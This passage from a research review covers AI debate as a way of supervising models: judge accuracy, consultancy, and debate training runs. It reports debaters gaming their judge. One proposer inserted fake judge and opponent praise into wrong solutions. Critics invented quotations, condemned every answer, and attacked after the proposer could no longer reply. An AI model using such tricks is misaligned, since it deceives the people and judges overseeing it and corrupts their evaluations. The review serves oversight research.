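With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the honest debater won 79% of the time. But the judge could already answer most of the questions correctly before the debate, and if anything, the debate led it to abandon some correct answers. Such a judge rewards honesty mainly on questions it can answer without a debate. When the researchers instructed the same model to hold a false general belief, the honest debater won only 8% of the time, less often than if the judge had decided without the debate.

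This last result may exaggerate how rarely AI judges change their answers. The instructions told the model to answer from the assigned point of view but also to change its answer if the debate gave good enough reasons, and the model may have given more weight to the first instruction. Other models responded differently. When given a false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the true statement 4% of the time before the debate and 20% after it, while GPT-5.2 fell from 17% to 6%.

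Combining verdicts also worked better with people than with AI judges. When Carro and colleagues grouped the human judges and weighted their votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, given a mixture of true and false beliefs, did not improve significantly by voting, and became less accurate when they had to discuss the debate and agree. When they discussed it without having to agree, a copy that was right but outnumbered changed its verdict more often than one that was wrong and outnumbered. Seven judges drawn from different models did improve through discussion, from 58.3% to 64.3%, but they also had different invented personalities, so the mixture of models may not have been the reason.

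### Why the results disagree

The experiments differ most in how much the judge could learn from the debate. Khan and colleagues' AI judge began at about 50% because it had never seen the story, and it could get the answer from a good quotation. Most of Carro and colleagues' AI judges began above 80% because the facts were probably in their training data, so debate could add little. When they were wrong, it was often because of a belief the researchers had given them, and changing a belief seems to be harder than supplying a missing fact. The human judges were unfamiliar with the subjects and also held some false beliefs, and they improved by an intermediate amount.

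Assigning sides partly explains why debate beats consultancy so consistently in some studies. If half the consultants have to defend a wrong answer, the judge often hears only an argument for that answer, and almost any opponent would help. Elasky and colleagues removed this handicap by letting the proposer defend its own solution, and two of their five pairs showed no benefit from debate. Carro and colleagues did assign sides, but debate did no better than consultancy when Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge.

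The effect of the judge's ability is less straightforward. Kenton and colleagues found that debate could reduce accuracy when the judge was very weak or was the same model as the debaters. Carro and colleagues found a similar pattern in their AI judges. Gemma 3 4B may have been too weak to evaluate the arguments, and Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too similar to the debaters to need them. But the human judges benefited, even though they presumably knew less about these subjects than any of the larger models. The conditions that Elasky and colleagues found may explain these results better, since a person who knows little can still check one claim against another, while a small model may just repeat the text it was given. Nobody has yet tested those conditions on human judges.

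All these win rates depend on how well the dishonest side argued. The debaters were mostly commercial models whose developers had trained them to be honest, so they may be poor at lying. Khan and colleagues saw signs of this in consultancy. When they selected arguments for persuasiveness, consultants with the wrong answer improved more than those with the right one, possibly because selection let them find deceptive arguments they would not normally have used. In debate, the same selection helped the honest side more, but only in a setting where an opponent could quote the story.

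## What do models learn when they are trained to win debates?

Tests that pick the most persuasive of several arguments can only find arguments the model would already write occasionally. Training changes what the model writes, so a debater could learn lies that these tests would never have found, or learn that the truth is easier to defend.

### Practice with assigned sides

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small Llama 3 model to debate about stories that the judge could not read. They say an earlier attempt by Anthropic (2023), which also used self-play and a trained judge, did not make the judge significantly more accurate.

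One debater defended the correct answer and the other defended the most tempting wrong one. At each turn the model wrote two speeches for the same side and was trained to favor the one that left the judge more confident in that side. Rewarding the judge's confidence directly worked slightly better than rewarding its logarithm. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that the researchers had trained on people's verdicts, partly because the ordinary version agreed with consultants 72% of the time.

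The debater's win rate against versions of itself from other stages of training rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Because the debaters were assigned sides, the judge's accuracy is also the honest side's win rate, so training helped the honest side slightly more than the dishonest one. Training consultants to persuade the same judge did not clearly change its accuracy.

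The debater and the consultant also learned different habits in training. By the end, the debater quoted nearly twice as many words from the story as it had at the start. The consultant seemed to quote less, and 98% of the quotations in its second speech were repeated from its first. When Arnesen and colleagues used GPT-4o as a new judge, the debaters that had done well with the original judge did well again (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned what worked on one judge.

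Refutation seems to have played little part in this. The judge was right 68% of the time after reading one consultant, and 72% when the researchers averaged its verdicts on two consultants who had argued opposite sides separately. Its accuracy rose to 75% when it read both consultants side by side, and to 77% when it read a debate. The judge was as accurate after one-turn debates, in which neither side could reply to the other, as after two-turn debates. Most of the benefit therefore came from hearing both sides, whereas in theory debate works because each side exposes the other's mistakes.

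The experiment also couldn't show whether a debate-trained model gives better answers, because its debaters never chose their own.

### Google DeepMind's training runs

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published training runs in which the proposer chose its own answer. They used mathematics problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The model being trained, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both proposer and critic. Each role had reasoning that neither the opponent nor the judge could see.

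The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the researchers left unchanged. It could solve about 66% of the problems on its own. The model being trained started slightly below that but soon surpassed the judge, as a new AI system might surpass an older one that supervises it. The judge voted eight times on whether the proposer's final answer was correct. The proposer's reward was the fraction of votes for "correct", and the critic's reward was the remaining fraction.

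For comparison, the researchers trained one proposer with the same judge but no critic, and another with an answer key. The table shows the highest accuracy each method reached on problems outside the training set.

| Source of the proposer's reward | Peak proposal accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with true labels, though that is a gain of only 2 percentage points. After the peak, accuracy stayed nearly as high when training included a critic, but without one it fell even as the proposer's reward kept rising. This difference matters more than the size of the gain, because a developer without true labels can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so can't tell when to stop training.

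The researchers also tracked how well the judge could tell right answers from wrong ones. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Here TP and FN are the numbers of correct answers that the judge accepted and rejected, and FP and TN are the numbers of wrong answers that it accepted and rejected. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are uncorrelated with the truth scores 0. As with macro-F1, a judge that accepts almost everything scores low. The judge's MCC fell steadily during training without a critic but remained stable for much longer with one.

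The 2-point difference in peak accuracy comes from three runs without a critic and four with one, which differed in their word limits and instructions. The researchers calculated a 99.87% probability that debate's peak was higher, but they warn that this figure is too high because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

The debate runs also learned more slowly, because their learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) was a quarter of the usual one and only half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. They might therefore have needed longer to find the judge's weaknesses. But accuracy in debate levelled off about 40% of the way through training and then held, so the slower pace may not be the whole explanation.

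### What the proposer learned without an opponent

The proposer trained without a critic learned to insert comments into its solutions in the voice of the judge, or of an opponent who had found nothing wrong. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

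In one problem, a boss adds nine numbered letters, in order, to the top of a secretary's pile during the day. The secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. By lunch, the secretary has typed letter 8. In how many orders could the secretary type the remaining letters after lunch?

The proposer assumed that letter 9 would always arrive next and be typed first, so it counted only the possible sets of the first seven letters still in the pile and answered 2⁷, or 128. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive after some of the others have been typed. Including these cases gives 704. The solution never mentions them. It includes an invented passage in which the opponent finds no flaws and several in which the judge admires the logic. The real judge repeated the argument and accepted it.

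The proposer trained with a critic didn't develop these habits, although it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. In one debate, its answer required an equation to have three positive solutions. The critic pointed out that the equation has only one real solution at the value in question, and the judge correctly rejected the answer.

### A critic told to be honest

The critics almost stopped conceding as training went on, although most of them had instructions to be an "Honest Broker" whose first duty was to the truth. For comparison, the researchers trained another critic with the same reward but told it to give the strongest evidence it could against every solution. By late in training, both kinds of critic looked for a fault in everything.

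Some of the faults were real, such as a step the proposer had skipped. Others were quibbles about the wording of the problem, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. The quibbles rarely won a majority of the judge's votes, but they sometimes won a few, and this payoff rule rewards every vote.

Training with this reward also overrode bad instructions. When the researchers told the proposer to give convincing wrong answers, it did so at first, sometimes revealing the instruction with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". With more training, it ignored the instruction and solved the problems, reaching about the same peak accuracy as before. This is a fairly mild test, as the researchers say, because a model can drop an instruction more easily than a habit learned in earlier training.

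The judge was also instructed to ignore persuasive language and warned that the critic would look for flaws even in correct solutions, but this didn't protect it. In preliminary runs with no length limit, the critiques grew until the critic was winning on almost every problem, and Kenton and colleagues report that the proposer's accuracy collapsed.

The researchers got their good results only after limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. Accuracy was similar at all three limits, but at 150 words the critic became more aggressive, used bold type, and occasionally dominated. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to hack the judge with current models unless the designer restricts them somehow.

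The critic has an advantage because it reads the solution before deciding how to attack it, while the proposer has to prepare for every possible attack. A word limit offsets this but also excludes some legitimate criticism. It may exclude little in competition mathematics, where a critic can often state a decisive error in a sentence or two. It could exclude much more when the flaw in a research plan takes a page to explain.

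### A weaker judge and a right of reply

To test debate when the judge can't solve the problem itself, the researchers turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its responses to fewer than 50 words. The proposer hacked this weakened judge fastest when there was no critic. Adding a critic slowed the decline in accuracy, and letting the proposer reply to the critic slowed it further, although the reply had made no difference with the normal judge. Accuracy with the weakened judge and the reply was nearly the same as with the normal judge and a critic alone.

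The debates were poor. The critic mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from the solution or claiming that the proposer had misread the problem, and it used capitals and bold type for emphasis. Almost all of its valid objections were about copying mistakes. When the proposer was allowed to reply, it answered in the same style and added accusations. The judge still paid more attention to the mathematics when it saw the reply, perhaps because it could compare two conflicting accounts of the same line.

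### Asking which of two answers is better

Kenton and colleagues also tried showing the judge two solutions to the same problem instead of a critique. The judge chose the better solution, which received a reward of 1, while the other received 0. The researchers had hoped that a correct solution would make a wrong one harder to believe.

The proposer learned to exploit the judge that compared two solutions faster than it exploited a judge that saw one solution at a time. According to the researchers, the comparing judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. This makes sense when both solutions have the same final answer, because the judge still has to pick one and the reward then depends on other features that influence its choice. A judge that sees one solution at a time can accept both or reject both. The test was preliminary, but it gives designers a reason to be careful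 about asking a judge which solution is better, even on questions that have a definite answer.

### When the critic talks the judge out of correct answers

Kenton and colleagues compare their runs with a concurrent experiment by another team, in which training made the proposer more accurate but judge hacking got worse. That team also trained a single model, a Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters, as both proposer and critic on mathematics problems. The judge was usually a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B. The critic spoke once in the shorter debate format, and the longer format added a reply from the proposer and a final turn for the critic.

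With the weaker judge, proposal accuracy rose in both formats and ended between that of a proposer without a critic and that of a proposer trained on an answer key. With a judge as capable as the debaters, all the methods did about equally well. That judge could tell right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly from the start, so a critic could help little.

Meanwhile, the critic learned to condemn every solution. It repeatedly and forcefully claimed that the work was incomplete or fell short of a proof, whether or not this was true. In the longer format, it first agreed that the solution seemed correct, then denounced it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. After about 50 training steps in this format, the weaker judge began to reject far more correct answers. The stronger judge also began to reject more of them, but the increase was slower and smaller.

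This evidence is weaker than DeepMind's. The published curves show only one run of each version, with a single random seed, and another run might have gone differently. The researchers had also worked harder on the instructions for debate than on those for the proposer without a critic.

The problems were easier as well. Kenton and colleagues point out that the model could already solve most of them, and they think this led the team to handicap it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens (a few hundred words). Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model learning to fit its solutions within that limit.

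The critics in both experiments tried to hack the judge. DeepMind's word limits kept this under control, but DeepMind also used harder data and more capable models, so it isn't clear how much of the difference between the experiments is due to the limits.

### How a proposer can improve under a judge who is often wrong

A proposer can become more accurate even while the judge rejects more and more correct answers. Arcadia Alignment, a research group working on debate, explains that the proposer can improve without the judge becoming more accurate, as long as the judge's signal is informative on average.

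Training compares a proposer's attempts with one another, so its effect depends on how much more often the judge accepts a correct answer than a wrong one. The table shows three invented judges who each assess 80 correct answers and 20 wrong ones.

| | Accepts correct answers | Accepts wrong answers | Judge accuracy | MCC | Extra reward for being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly careful judge | 80% | 40% | 76% | 0.36 | 0.40 |
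| Judge who accepts almost everything | 99% | 95% | 80% | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Judge under the influence of a harsh critic | 20% | 5% | 35% | 0.16 | 0.15 |

The third judge is wrong about two-thirds of the time, but a correct answer still earns 0.15 more than a wrong one, so the proposer has an incentive to be correct. The second judge is the most accurate but provides the weakest incentive, so a developer who chose between these judges by accuracy alone would pick the worst one for training.

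The harsh critic still slows training because it cuts the reward for being right from 0.40 to 0.15. Random variation in the votes then hides more of the signal, so training needs more attempts to find it. If the critic becomes so effective that the judge rejects everything, the signal disappears. And if its attacks work better on correct answers than on wrong ones, perhaps because correct solutions are longer and offer more to quibble about, training will make the proposer worse.

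These averages also hide differences among wrong answers. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of correct answers and 10% of ordinary wrong ones, but 99% of wrong answers that include a compliment from the judge. If such answers are rare at first, the judge's average accuracy will be high. Training will still push the proposer towards them, because the judge accepts them most often. This is roughly what happened in DeepMind's runs without a critic, where accuracy rose before it fell. A developer therefore has to keep measuring the judge on the answers that the proposer currently gives.

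### Does it matter if the critic lies?

Kenton and colleagues argue that a debate can be working properly even when the critic lies, because only the proposer's first answer matters at deployment. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer, who makes the strongest case available whether or not the client is guilty. It is a good sign if the proposer's answers can withstand such a critic.

One of their runs supports this. They used the weakened judge and told both debaters to mislead it. The critic kept inventing errors throughout training, and the judge's verdicts were worse than in ordinary debate, but the proposer still reached roughly the same peak accuracy.

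The critic and the proposer are the same model, so rewarding the critic for making up a quotation changes the weights that will later answer users. Kenton and colleagues mention that the two roles may interfere with each other's learning, and that keeping separate weights would double the memory needed for them. They also say that the main purpose of debate is to avoid rewarding bad behaviour, because a model rewarded often enough for getting round its instructions might come to act as if the ends justify the means. The same reasoning seems to apply to a critic rewarded for bluffing. They measured mathematical accuracy, so their results can't show whether the bluffing spread to anything else.

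A dishonest critic is also less useful after training. Developers might occasionally want to hold a full debate over a deployed model's answer to catch something suspicious, but they would learn little from a critic that claims to find a catastrophic flaw in every answer.

The researchers were not happy with their critic. It pointed out specific mistakes, but it also demanded in capital letters that the judge rule against the proposer, which sometimes worked.

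### Does the critic need training?

If training the critic causes so much trouble, a designer might train only the proposer. Arcadia Alignment tested this idea in 2026 without retraining any model. It used best-of-N, which imitates training by having a model write many answers and favouring those that score well.

For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution, and 20 replies to each critique. That took about 52,500 calls to the model and cost around $500 a question. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged the results, and the researchers used the probability it gave to "yes, this solution is correct" as the score. Suppose a debater draws n of its N answers at random, with repeats allowed, and keeps the one with the highest score. The chance that it keeps the answer in position r, counting up from the lowest score, is

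(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

With 50 solutions, ten draws include the highest-scoring one about 18% of the time, compared with 2% for a single draw. Increasing the number of draws, n, therefore acts like more training. The critic uses the same formula with the order reversed, since it does better when the judge's score is low. The researchers could strengthen one debater without changing the other, which is difficult in real training.

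The experiment used 28 questions involving programming, grid puzzles and proofs in Lean. With no critic, choosing the solutions the judge rated highly raised accuracy on the grid puzzles by about 20 percentage points but lowered it on the programming problems. Adding a critic, without selecting for strong critiques, reduced this judge hacking and generally made the chosen solutions more accurate. Adding a reply helped further with programming and puzzles but made results worse in Lean. Selecting the strongest critiques made almost no further difference compared with simply having a critic.

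One programming problem shows how a stronger critique could help the judge. The problem asks for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a branching network, and the proposer had guessed a formula from a single example. The simplest case that exposes the error is a row of three points with the walk starting in the middle, for which the formula gives 6 steps. A weak critique that also calculated 6 for this case left the judge 59% confident in the wrong program. The judge's confidence fell to zero with a strong critique that calculated 4 and concluded that the formula had failed.

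The right answer is 5. The strong critique correctly rejected the formula, but it relied on a miscalculation that the judge didn't notice. Selection had found a more convincing critique, and in this case its conclusion was also true. On another problem, where even the strongest critiques contained no working counterexample, choosing among them lowered accuracy. Elasky and colleagues had likewise found that a critic helps only if it can find mistakes that the judge would miss.

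A follow-up in the comments suggests that much of the critics' value came from having many critiques. Averaging the judge's score over many ordinary critiques of a solution raised accuracy a lot, while picking out the most damaging critique added little, except in programming debates that included a reply. Averaging reduces the effect of quirks in any one critique. In DeepMind's runs, the proposer's solution normally faced one critique at a time, so generating several might help.

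Arcadia Alignment calls its result on critic training inconclusive. There were few questions, the debaters had no private reasoning, and strong selection from a limited pool makes the estimates noisy. Best-of-N also works on each question separately, so it can't reproduce tricks that a model learns on one problem and then uses on all of them, such as the proposer's impersonations and the critic's blanket condemnations.

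Kenton and colleagues came to the opposite view, that the proposer and critic have to learn together. In their preliminary experiments, a proposer trained against a fixed critic did no better than one with no critic. The results may be compatible. A proposer that can only choose among 50 existing solutions has little room to exploit a fixed critic's mistakes, while one whose weights change over thousands of attempts can learn what that critic tends to miss. If so, a fixed critic would be enough for light training but would fail under heavier training.

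### Good incentives that taught nothing

Unlike DeepMind's payoff rule, prover-estimator debate comes with a proof that it has an equilibrium in which the prover almost always answers correctly. The proof doesn't show that training will reach that equilibrium. In *When Debate Fails*, a paper for an AAAI symposium, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models to play prover-estimator debate.

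The questions were about long stories. The prover broke each answer into subclaims for the estimator to assess, and a stronger model settled the last subclaim by majority vote over several checks. Training penalised the estimator by the squared error of its probabilities, and rewarded the prover for finding subclaims the estimator got wrong and for reaching correct final answers.

Neither the prover nor the estimator learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% with no upward trend. The prover's average reward was mostly below zero, and a measure of how far it had moved from the original model remained almost flat. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better than the first, which had 1 billion. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave nearly everything a probability close to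 50%.

Guan and Hou attribute this failure to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and the way training adjusts a model. They say the failure is structural and not merely a matter of scale. Their evidence doesn't establish that, because the models were small, the debates were shallow, and the stronger model's verdicts were noisy. A prover that can't divide a claim sensibly will fail under any payoff rule. The prover also hardly changed during training, so the experiment can't show that the rule teaches dishonesty.

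It does show that several parts of the game have to work before the incentives can have any effect. If the subclaims are incoherent, the verdicts on them are close to random, the estimator has nothing stable to learn, and the prover can't benefit from the estimator's mistakes. Guan and Hou propose building the game in stages. They would first use subclaims that a program can check, then train the estimator alone until its probabilities are reliable on new subclaims, and only then let the prover learn to beat it.
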